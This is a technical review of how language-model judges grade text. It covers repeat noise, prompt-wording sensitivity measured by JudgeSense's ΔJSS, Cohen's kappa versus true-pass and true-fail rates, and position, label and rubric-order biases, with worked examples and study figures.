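# Prompt sensitivity and inherited bias in language-model judges, and how wrong grades go unnoticed

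## How a language model grades, and the ways a grade can be wrong

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades text written by another model or by a person. Whoever runs the evaluation sends the judge an instruction and the text, and the judge returns a verdict, which can be a label such as "correct", a choice between two answers, or a score.

Much of the evaluation of language models now relies on such verdicts. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, benchmarks that compare models on open-ended requests, take their scores from judges, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry. Safety testers use judges to decide whether a reply to a hostile or delicate prompt breaks a rule. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system that automatically generates attacks on models, asks each of several judges whether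 a single reply violates a written description of the expected behaviour. Judges also supply training data, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists as a use alongside rankings and leaderboards. A developer has a judge compare pairs of answers, fits a reward model (a model that outputs a score for any single answer) to those comparisons, and then trains the language model to give answers that score well, so wrong verdicts change the model itself rather than just its benchmark score.

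People did this grading before, and they are slow and expensive. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used 5,982 human ratings, three for each of 1,994 answers, and the annotators first went through training and a 350-task pilot with an accuracy bar of 80%. A language-model judge can grade the same set in a few thousand automated calls. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) in April 2026. Older automatic measures, such as ROUGE and BLEU, are also cheaper than human grading, but they score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, which is a poor guide to quality when a question has many good answers.

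The practice took its current form with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected answers from six models, had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare them, and checked its choices against about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters in 85% of cases, while the voters agreed with one another in 81%. When ties were counted, and GPT-4's verdict was treated as a tie whenever it changed after the two answers swapped places, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and the voters and 63% among the voters. GPT-4 still agreed with the voters about as often as they agreed with one another, but about one comparison in three ended in disagreement.

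### From template to verdict

One question that Zheng and colleagues used describes a man who buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280. Suppose the model being tested answers $295, and a judge is asked to grade that answer.

The prompt starts from a template, a fixed instruction with empty slots. Templates can be very short. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses one that reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only.", followed by a slot for the statement. A script copies the question and the $295 answer into the slots of the evaluator's chosen template and sends the resulting string to the judge.

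From that string the judge computes a probability for every token that might come next. Several tokens can express the same verdict ("YES", "Yes", "yes"), so a careful reading adds them up. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula:

$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

Here *Y* is the total probability of all the tokens that express YES, and *N* is the total for NO. If *Y* is 0.58, *N* is 0.32 and all other tokens total 0.10, then *p*(YES) is 0.58/0.90, or about 0.64.

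Software then picks a token according to a setting called temperature. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, which here is YES. At 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities, so about a third of the verdicts in this example would be NO. Either way, the record shows only the chosen word, so a YES with a probability of 0.64 looks the same as one with a probability of 0.99. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the probability-weighted average of all the options was more accurate than the single most probable verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

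Many templates ask for an explanation before the verdict, which changes what the verdict token's probability means. In 279 verdicts that followed written reasoning, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a median probability of 1.000 on the verdict token and a minimum of 0.99998. The reasoning had already determined the verdict and the token only repeated it, so a probability near 1 there doesn't show that the case was clear.

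To save money, some evaluation software doesn't have the judge generate any text. It compares the probabilities of the permitted verdict tokens at the first position and takes the most probable one as the verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this shortcut on five small open models of at most 8 billion parameters. Three judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs from a benchmark of difficult technical questions. When a judge did open with a verdict letter, its text then concluded the opposite in up to 5.5% of cases. The shortcut changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so it is mainly a problem for people who study how a judge behaves.

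When the judge writes text, a parser must extract the verdict. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, tries six searches in order: a boxed "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", the word in bold, phrases such as "verdict:", a reply that opens with the word, sentences such as "the solution is ...", and the last occurrence of either word anywhere, with a rule to stop "incorrect" from matching as "correct". If all six fail, the verdict is undefined and adds nothing to the judge's count of right answers. On one task in *JudgeSense*, a Claude Sonnet judge refused 24.7% of requests and gave unusable output on another 22.4%. An evaluator who silently dropped those items would be grading only the rest.

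### Four formats

Evaluators put the question to a judge in four common ways. The bookstore item fits all of them:

| Format | Example prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Rate this answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and clarity. Question: {question} Answer: {answer} | A score |
| Pairwise | Which answer to the question is better? Reply A, B or TIE. Question: {question} A: {answer 1} B: {answer 2} | A choice |
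| Rubric | Mark each criterion YES or NO. (1) The answer states one total. (2) Each multiplication is right. (3) The total equals the sum of its parts. Question: {question} Answer: {answer} | One label per criterion |
| Reference answer | The correct total is $280. Does this answer give the same total? Reply YES or NO. Answer: {answer} | A label |

Pairwise grading requires only a comparison, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 pairs for six models to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise grading needs one call per answer, but it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues warn that its scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. The other two formats, rubrics and reference answers, add information and can be combined with either method. A rubric breaks "good" into criteria that someone can check separately. With a reference answer,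 the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself, which suits factual questions. Han and colleagues used a reference-based metric in which the judge assigns 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact match. They ran two prompts that showed the reference and the answer in different orders, divided each score by 4 and averaged the two.

### Five kinds of fault

A judge can go wrong at several points along this path, and the remedies differ.

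Repeat noise is variation in a judge's verdicts when the same prompt is repeated. Yagubyan ran 29 comparisons 50 times each on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict for their question. The share ranged from zero on about three in ten questions to 56% on the worst one. At temperature 0, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The sample is small, and the answer pairs were deliberately close in quality, which should raise the rates. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so some reversals may be due to order rather than repeat noise.

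Prompt sensitivity is a change of verdict when the wording changes but the question does not. "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" call for the same decision, so if a judge answers YES to one and NO to the other, its verdict depends partly on the phrasing. Because noise alone causes some reversals, Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract a judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across two wordings before attributing any change to the wording.

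Bias is a steady preference for something outside the grading criteria, such as an answer's length, its author or its place in the prompt. Some biases are inherited from the judge's training data. Repeating the same grading task does not reveal a bias. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks the first answer would score perfectly on a repeat test. They found two real judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had repeat reliability above 0.95 and a marked preference for one position.

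Plain error is a wrong verdict that no such preference explains. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 the bookstore question with two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it chose $295 as correct. In its explanation, it calculated the three subtotals correctly but then added $100, $90 and $90 to get $295. It seems to have taken that total from the prompt, since it answered $280 when asked the question alone. Over ten mathematics questions, each graded with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. It did so only 3 times when the researchers first had it solve each problem separately and then included its solution in the prompt as a reference answer. This was a small test of a 2023 model, but it shows that a judge that can solve a problem may still grade answers to it wrongly.

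A judge is poorly calibrated when its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A judge that reports 95% confidence in a set of verdicts but gets only 70% of them right is overconfident, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a well-calibrated judge.

A judge can be perfectly stable and always wrong. *JudgeSense* gives the maximum stability score of 1.0 to a judge that returns the same wrong verdict under both wordings of every item. This is intentional, because it measures accuracy separately. Majority voting over repeated runs also can't correct a judge that is usually wrong. Yagubyan calculated that 11 runs are enough, on average, for the majority to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability, which removes most of the noise. But if the usual verdict on the bookstore item is $295, extra runs make that answer look more reliable without correcting it.

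### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Finding errors takes labels from outside the judge, usually human ones. Agreement is the share of items on which the two give the same label. Suppose that people grade 100 answers and pass 90 of them, and that a judge grades the same answers as follows:

| | Humans pass | Humans fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 2 | 4 |
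| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge passes 88 of the 90 correct answers and fails 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so agreement is (88 + 2)/100, or 90%. It passes the other eight wrong answers. A program that passed every answer without reading it would also reach 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement *p_o* is 0.90. The chance agreement *p_e* is the agreement expected if the two raters assigned labels at random but kept their own pass rates. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.864 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004, so *p_e* is 0.868. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.868)/(1 − 0.868) = 0.032/0.132, or about 0.24. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0, as it does for the program that passes everything.

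Judges in real evaluations can also err in the other direction, by failing good answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, reports 88.3% agreement between its judge and human raters, slightly less than in the example. The judge passed an answer that humans had failed in only 0.9% of cases, but failed one that humans had passed in 10.8%. Those figures give a kappa of about 0.74. Two judges can therefore have almost the same rate of agreement with humans even though one passes most bad answers and the other fails some good ones.

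Kappa is often much lower than agreement. Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with the human votes of MT-Bench and found that kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below agreement for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and the agreement figure leaves out ties that the benchmark's human labels include.

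An average kappa can also mask large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three judges apply a seven-point rubric to chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, with criteria such as whether the reply validated a delusion. Average kappa against the human consensus was 0.66, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge.

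One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 90% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.80 on a set split evenly between the two, but about 0.43 on a set where 95% of the answers are correct. Partly for this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to using kappa to choose judges, and it notes that lopsided sets are common in safety evaluations.

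The true-pass rate (the share of correct answers that the judge passes) and the true-fail rate (the share of wrong answers that it fails) avoid the problem. In the 100-answer example they are 98% and 20%, so the judge passes most wrong answers. The two rates also determine how far a reported score is from the true one. This judge would report a pass rate of 96% for the model under test, when the human graders gave it 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases its correction on these two rates.

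## Rewording the instruction

JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues built to measure prompt sensitivity, includes differently worded instructions for the same task. One is "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)", and another is "Score this text's coherence: 1 (incoherent) through 5 (very coherent)".

### Measuring the cost of a new wording

The basic measure is the Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS), the share of items on which a judge returns the same verdict under two wordings:

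$$\text{JSS} = \frac{\text{items with the same verdict under both wordings}}{\text{all items graded under both wordings}}$$

A JSS of 0.8 means that the verdict changed on one item in five. To take out repeat noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract a judge's agreement across exact repeats from its agreement across wordings:

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{reworded}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{repeated}}$$

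The result is negative when a new wording changes more verdicts than a plain repeat does.

Results from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, show why the subtraction is needed. When the researchers called the model directly, its coherence scores matched on 79.2% of items across wordings and 99.8% across repeats, so nearly all the changes came from the wording (ΔJSS = −0.206). They then ran it on the same items inside an agent harness, software that runs a model as an agent. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Agreement fell to 56.0% across wordings and 68.4% across exact repeats. About 32% of the scores therefore changed with no rewording, so attributing the full 44% disagreement across wordings to the wording would overstate its effect.

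The subtraction has a weakness of its own. Inside the harness ΔJSS was −0.124, so the judge looked less sensitive to wording than before, although it had become far less reliable. The same thing happened on all four of the benchmark's tasks:

| Task | Repeat agreement, direct calls | Repeat agreement, harness | ΔJSS, direct calls | ΔJSS, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.000 | 0.910 | −0.044 | −0.010 |
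| Coherence | 0.998 | 0.684 | −0.206 | −0.124 |
| Relevance | 0.990 | 0.829 | −0.058 | −0.029 |
| Preference | 0.965 | 0.881 | −0.081 | −0.012 |

The reason is mathematical. For a given item, let *p_k* be the probability that the judge returns verdict *k* under the first wording, and *q_k* the probability under the second. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability Σ*p_k*², two runs of the second with probability Σ*q_k*², and one run of each with probability Σ*p_k* *q_k*. Subtracting the average of the two repeat figures from the last one gives, for each item,

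$$\Delta\text{JSS} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

A judge that always answers YES under the first wording and always NO under the second has a ΔJSS of −1. A noisy judge that answers YES 60% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second has a ΔJSS of only −0.04, because its answers agree 52% of the time when the wording is repeated and 48% of the time across wordings. The new wording reversed the more likely verdict in both cases, but noise hides almost all of the effect in the second.

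For this reason Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret ΔJSS when repeat agreement is below 0.90. They chose that limit after a pilot in which a wrong decoding setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and masked the whole effect of wording. The rule removed 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. They acknowledge that it also raises their largest result, the average loss on coherence, from 0.158 to 0.181.

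Under this formula, ΔJSS is negative whenever a new wording shifts the judge's probabilities at all, so a negative value proves very little. The researchers therefore tested whether the average loss was larger than 0.02, which they set as the smallest loss that would matter in practice.

### What 25 judges lost

The current edition of JudgeSense has 880 items with human labels, all from existing datasets. Each task has five templates, and each item appears under two of them. The 25 judges range from Llama 3.1 8B to 2026 models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, and all but one ran at temperature 0.

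| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Average ΔJSS | Loss reliably above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 250 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is accurate | 250 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | 130 | −0.045 | No |
| Relevance | Which of two passages fits a query better | 250 | −0.034 | No |

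The last column depends on whether the judges are treated as independent. Seven of the 25 are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so a phrase that skews one model's grades may well skew the others', and seven such models are weaker evidence than seven unrelated ones. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated every judge as independent, all four tasks passed the 0.02 test. When they grouped the judges by developer, the standard errors grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and only coherence and factuality passed. Preference failed narrowly and relevance failed clearly. They also set the threshold after seeing the first judge's results, and with a threshold of 0.05 only coherence would have passed.

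Coherence stands out partly because a five-point scale allows more ways to disagree than two labels do. When the scores are merged into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss shrinks to 0.074, still the largest of the four. A small loss on a two-label task may mean only that the labels are too coarse to show the change, because a judge whose probability of YES drops from 0.95 to 0.55 will still answer YES at temperature 0.

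The averages hide large differences between judges. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332. The Llama model gave identical scores when the same prompt was repeated, so an evaluator who ran only that test would have missed that it changed a third of its scores when the instruction was reworded.

Larger or newer models aren't necessarily steadier. Three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 respectively on factuality, and 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036 on relevance. Llama 4 Scout lost 0.330 on coherence, almost as much as the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

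Wording can also affect whether a judge gives a usable verdict. On the relevance task, the parser couldn't read 32.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs under one side of the template pairs and 12.2% under the other. Some templates used the wording "A or B only" and others just "A or B", which may account for part of the difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't count this judge's loss of 0.158 as evidence about its judgment. The judge also refused about a quarter of the relevance requests, so its JSS on this task could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on how it would have answered them.

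The benchmark's main weakness is that nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. A program confirmed that both templates in each pair request the same labels, that neither reverses the question and that both use the vocabulary of their task. Models also checked the pairs, but the researchers discarded the result as circular because those models had consulted the code that generated the pairs. If a judge treats "factually correct" as a stricter standard than "accurate", its changed verdicts are a reasonable response to a different question. The templates also differ in layout. The query begins almost halfway through one relevance template and near the start of another.

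The sample also includes no OpenAI models and no languages other than English. The results apply only to these twenty templates, which are not a random sample of possible wordings. In 36 of the 87 combinations that the researchers interpreted, there were too few data to detect an effect as small as the one they estimated. This matters little for the averages, but it makes rankings of individual judges unreliable on tasks with small effects.

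### The withdrawn first edition

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier edition of JudgeSense after review, and figures from that edition should not be used. The paper described its items as drawn from benchmarks, but they were written directly into the source code. The correct answer came first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always replied "A" looked perfectly accurate and stable, and most judges' stability scores on those tasks reflected only the order of the answers.

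One of the factuality templates also reversed the question, asking whether a response contained errors, so the correct answer for an accurate response was NO. A judge that understood both templates would answer YES to one and NO to the other for the same response, and the scoring counted this as a change of verdict. The rate of apparent changes was almost the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the benchmark because real sensitivity would vary between models.

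That edition tested three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the claim after testing 25 judges from eight developers and finding that the two matter about equally.

The rebuild introduced new faults of the same kind, which the researchers fixed. At one point the program assigned template pairs in a fixed rotation that lined up with the alternation of true and false statements, so the template pair alone revealed the correct answer. In the preference task, some responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, and a consistent judge would have been marked wrong on nearly half the items. Ordinary checks of the labels and sources missed these problems, which the researchers found by looking for ways to predict the answer without reading the text. In the released version, always choosing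 the first answer scores 50%, choosing the longer one scores 48% to 51%, and choosing the passage that shares more words with the query scores 54%.

### Fifty repeats and a second template

In his experiment with 50 runs per comparison, Yagubyan calculated a flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

If a judge picks A in 40 runs out of 50, B in 8 and a tie in 2, its flip rate is 20%. Because there are three possible verdicts, the rate can exceed 50%, as it did on the worst question in the study. For the study's two small OpenAI judges, about half of the questions averaged a flip rate of 2.9% and the other half averaged 23.6%, so the overall mean of 13.6% doesn't describe a typical question. The unstable questions were mostly in coding, writing and reasoning.

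To test wording, he took ten of the questions and ran each one 20 times under each of two templates. The majority verdict changed between templates on two of the ten questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on three with GPT-4.1-mini, or five of 20 cases in total.

This result needs some caution before it is quoted as "a quarter of verdicts depend on the prompt". The two templates differed in content as well as wording. Only the second told the judge to "think step by step". The first listed qualities to compare, such as correctness and completeness, while the second asked only which response better satisfied the request. The experiment also lacked the control that JudgeSense has. When a judge is evenly split on a question, two batches of 20 runs under the same template can produce different majorities, and the study doesn't report how often that would happen. With only 20 cases, the 95%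 confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%, even if the cases are treated as independent.

Yagubyan also found that the format of the request changes how decisive a judge appears. He had both judges score each response separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The average difference between the two responses to a question was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of responses significantly higher than the other overall. But when the same judges compared the responses directly, they often chose the same winner in every run. He calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap and argues that forcing a choice produces clear winners even when the differences are weak or non-existent.

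The scores don't fully support the claim that the differences are non-existent. Repeated scores for one response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the standard error is about 0.085 for an average of 50 scores and about 0.12 for the difference between two such averages. A gap of 0.36 is three times that, so GPT-4.1-mini may well have had small but real preferences. The significance test compared the two sets of responses across all questions, so a preference for one response on some questions could cancel a preference for the other elsewhere. The scores also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room to separate good answers. The judges could also declare a tie, so the choice was not strictly forced.

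The experiment does show that a lopsided pairwise result is a poor guide to the size of the difference between two responses. A response that wins 50 comparisons out of 50 may score only slightly higher with the same judge. A single score is no more reliable, since its 95% margin of error was about ±1.2 points, several times the typical gap between the two responses.

### Evidence that wording matters less

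Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found judges to be a source of stability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, they argue that much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to language models comes from how those studies scored the answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks under 12 templates and compared two kinds of scoring. The older kind used fixed rules, such as extracting an answer by pattern matching or taking the multiple-choice option with the highest probability. The newer kind used a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

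On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the older rule-based scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. The rules had been marking correct answers wrong because of their form.

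For MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the researchers also fixed this without a judge, using a rule-based scorer that simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent. The scorer's rankings were about as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

These results are compatible with JudgeSense because the two studies reworded different prompts. Hua and colleagues varied the instruction to the models under test and kept the judge's own instruction essentially fixed for each benchmark. Their judge was also given the correct answer, so it mostly had to recognise the same answer in different words. A judge that does this well can still grade a summary's coherence differently when someone rewords its instruction.

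The human check also suggests that the models under test were not completely stable. Annotators graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and wrong under others. The figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Overall accuracy can still stay steady if gains on some questions offset losses on others.

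*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the judge's own prompt more directly, using judges to grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems. It compares three prompts that differ far more than the pairs in JudgeSense: a detailed rubric with scores from 1 to 10, a proof-grading prompt with scores from 0 to 7, and a simple question about whether the solution was correct. Two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, graded every solution 64 times under each prompt, and the researchers averaged the results. Changing the prompt changed the scores but hardly changed the order of the solutions, with rank correlations between prompts of 0.91 to 0.96.

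Two features of the design help reconcile this with the losses in JudgeSense. First, averaging 64 runs removes most of the repeat noise and turns a yes-or-no verdict into a fine scale, since a solution can be judged correct in anywhere from 0 to 64 runs. Second, rank correlation ignores any change that affects all items alike. If one wording gives three summaries scores of 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 and the JSS is 0. The coherence results in JudgeSense show some of this pattern. Most changes were of a single point, and a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses had a median of 0.82 across the 25 judges.

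Which measure matters depends on what the evaluator does with the scores. An evaluator picking the best of ten solutions can tolerate a wording that raises every score by a point, but the same shift is a problem for one who reports that a model "scored 4.1" or passes every answer rated 4 or more, because the same model would get a different result under another template.

The stable ranking was also often wrong. Son and colleagues paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and under the default prompt the two judges scored the correct one higher only about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Changing the prompt would not have revealed this, since the other prompts produced nearly the same ranking.

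### Do any wording rules carry over?

JudgeSense can't show which wording evaluators should use, because each item appears under only one pair of templates. A template that seems steadier may simply have had easier items.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested specific changes to the prompt on a different kind of task. Its judges graded plans in which a model calls a series of software tools to carry out a request. A judge gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: whether the model chose the right tools, supplied the right arguments, put the calls in the right order and covered the whole request. A program scored the same plans against a known correct one. The researchers measured how close the judges' scores came to the program's, with 100% meaning an exact match.

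Their first test compared a structured prompt, with a rubric for each criterion, against a free-form one. When Qwen3-32B graded plans from Llama 3.3 70B and saw the correct plan, the structured prompt brought its scores 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points closer to the program's, the largest improvement from any setting in the study. The researchers then repeated the test with QwQ-32B as the judge and plans from SmolLM3-3B, a much smaller model. The gain fell to 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, and on hard requests the free-form prompt was 0.8 points better. Both the judge and the model under test had changed, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible for the difference.

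Judges are also commonly instructed to reason before answering, which made almost no difference here. With QwQ-32B, turning reasoning on or off changed agreement with the program by at most 0.3 points across 24 comparisons. This doesn't rule out the "think step by step" instruction as a cause of the changed majorities in Yagubyan's experiment, because the two studies measured different things. An average over thousands of plans can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions, and Yagubyan's questions were deliberately close calls.

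In the last test, Verma and colleagues changed a small part of the prompt, the default score used when the judge had no correct plan to compare with. They lowered it from 1.0 to 0.5 and averaged the results of six judges on hard requests. The judges' scores moved closer to the program's by 1 point or less for plans from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4, by 4.1 points for plans from Llama 3.1 8B, and by 5.6 points for plans from SmolLM3-3B.

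The difference makes sense, because a generous default does little harm when most of the work is good, but when much of it is wrong, the judge gives credit for errors it missed. An evaluator who chose a template by testing it on strong models could therefore keep the generous default without noticing the problem, and overrate the weakest models in the comparison.

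## Order, scales and earlier scores in the prompt

Even when the instruction's wording stays the same, rearranging the rest of the prompt can change a judge's verdicts. In pairwise grading, the simplest rearrangement is to swap the two answers.

### The order of the two answers

Suppose an evaluator checks a judge on 100 pairs of answers, and the script that builds the prompts always puts the better answer first. A judge that replies "A" every time gets 100% right, and it gives the same replies when the test is repeated. If the evaluator then swaps the answers in each pair, the judge still replies "A" and gets 0% right. Its average over both orders is 50%, the same as random guessing would be expected to get.

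The swap test presents each pair of answers to the judge in both orders. A judge that replies A in the first run and B in the second has chosen the same answer twice. A judge that replies A both times has favoured the first position on that pair, and one that replies B both times has favoured the second.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran the test on 1,120 pairs with three small or inexpensive judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts across the two answer orders on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Some of these inconsistencies may come from random variation between runs rather than position bias.

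The direction of the failures helps separate the two causes. If noise were the only cause, a judge would choose the first position twice about as often as it chose the second position twice. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted both kinds of failure on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position twice on 794 pairs and the first position twice on one. For GPT-4o-mini, the counts were 273 for the second position and 27 for the first. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they were 68 and 38.

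The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports, citing Shi and colleagues, that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This would happen if, for example, a judge in effect added half a point to whichever answer came second. An answer that was two points better would still win in either order, but if the gap were only 0.3 points, whichever answer came second would win. Rates of position bias from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, because the same judge will look more biased on a set with many close pairs.

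Averaging over both orders removes the advantage a model gets from its position. Suppose a judge compares answers from models X and Y on 100 pairs. On 60 pairs it chooses the same answer in both orders, 30 times for each model, and on the other 40 it always picks the first answer. If X always comes first, it wins 70% of the comparisons. If each pair is judged in both orders, and a pair where the verdict changes counts as a tie worth half a win, X scores 50%.

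But that 50% may be wrong too. If people would prefer X on 30 of the 40 tied pairs, X should have won 60% overall. The second run shows that the judge couldn't separate those answers, but not which ones are better. *JudgeLM* (2023) objects to the method for this reason, calling it a compromise that doubles the cost without making the judge more reliable. It instead trains a judge on examples in both orders. Averaging also doesn't correct a judge that picks the same wrong answer both times.

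Correcting for order can improve accuracy only slightly even when the bias is large. *LCES* (2025), which scores student essays by comparing them in pairs, found that Mistral 7B changed 51.4% of its verdicts on one essay set when the order of each pair was reversed. Correcting for order raised its agreement with the human scores only from 0.510 to 0.536, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement fell slightly, from 0.664 to 0.658.

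### Labels, and an instruction that backfired

The names of the options affect judges' choices, as does their order. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes experiments at the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Across eight models from 2025 or earlier, judges chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Small changes, such as renaming the options "(A)" and "(B)", moved the preference by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced it by 4 to 7 points, so the preference seems to come partly from the label and partly from the position.

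Padolsey also tried telling the judges to avoid position bias. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", this instruction increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 points. In another set-up, where the choices had been more balanced, the judges picked option A only 26.6% of the time with the instruction. They may have overcorrected, but Padolsey didn't test why this happened. The essay gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the exact figures are less reliable than the finding that the instruction can make position bias worse.

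Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested a similar instruction on rubrics. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the score options reduced their measure of position bias by only 1%. Showing it worked examples of a very low and a very high score reduced the bias by about a third.

### The order of scores and criteria

Pointwise grading involves only one answer, but a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5 is still a list. Xu and colleagues treat it as a multiple-choice question. They graded each item ten times, rotating the list so that every score appeared twice in every place. A judge that ignored the order would choose each place 20% of the time, however generous or strict it was. On SummEval, the six judges chose the first and last places at these rates:

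| Judge | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Since the prompts were the same for all six, no single order suits every judge. Changing the temperature did not remove the bias.

When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also affects the results. Xu and colleagues changed the positions of criteria such as coherence and relevance, then compared each criterion's average score in the positions where it scored highest and lowest. The gap averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 for one criterion graded by Qwen3.5-9B. Padolsey found a smaller effect, with clarity scores about 3.5% lower when that criterion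 came last. In one of his cases, a model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, and 4 when the prompt also included other criteria.

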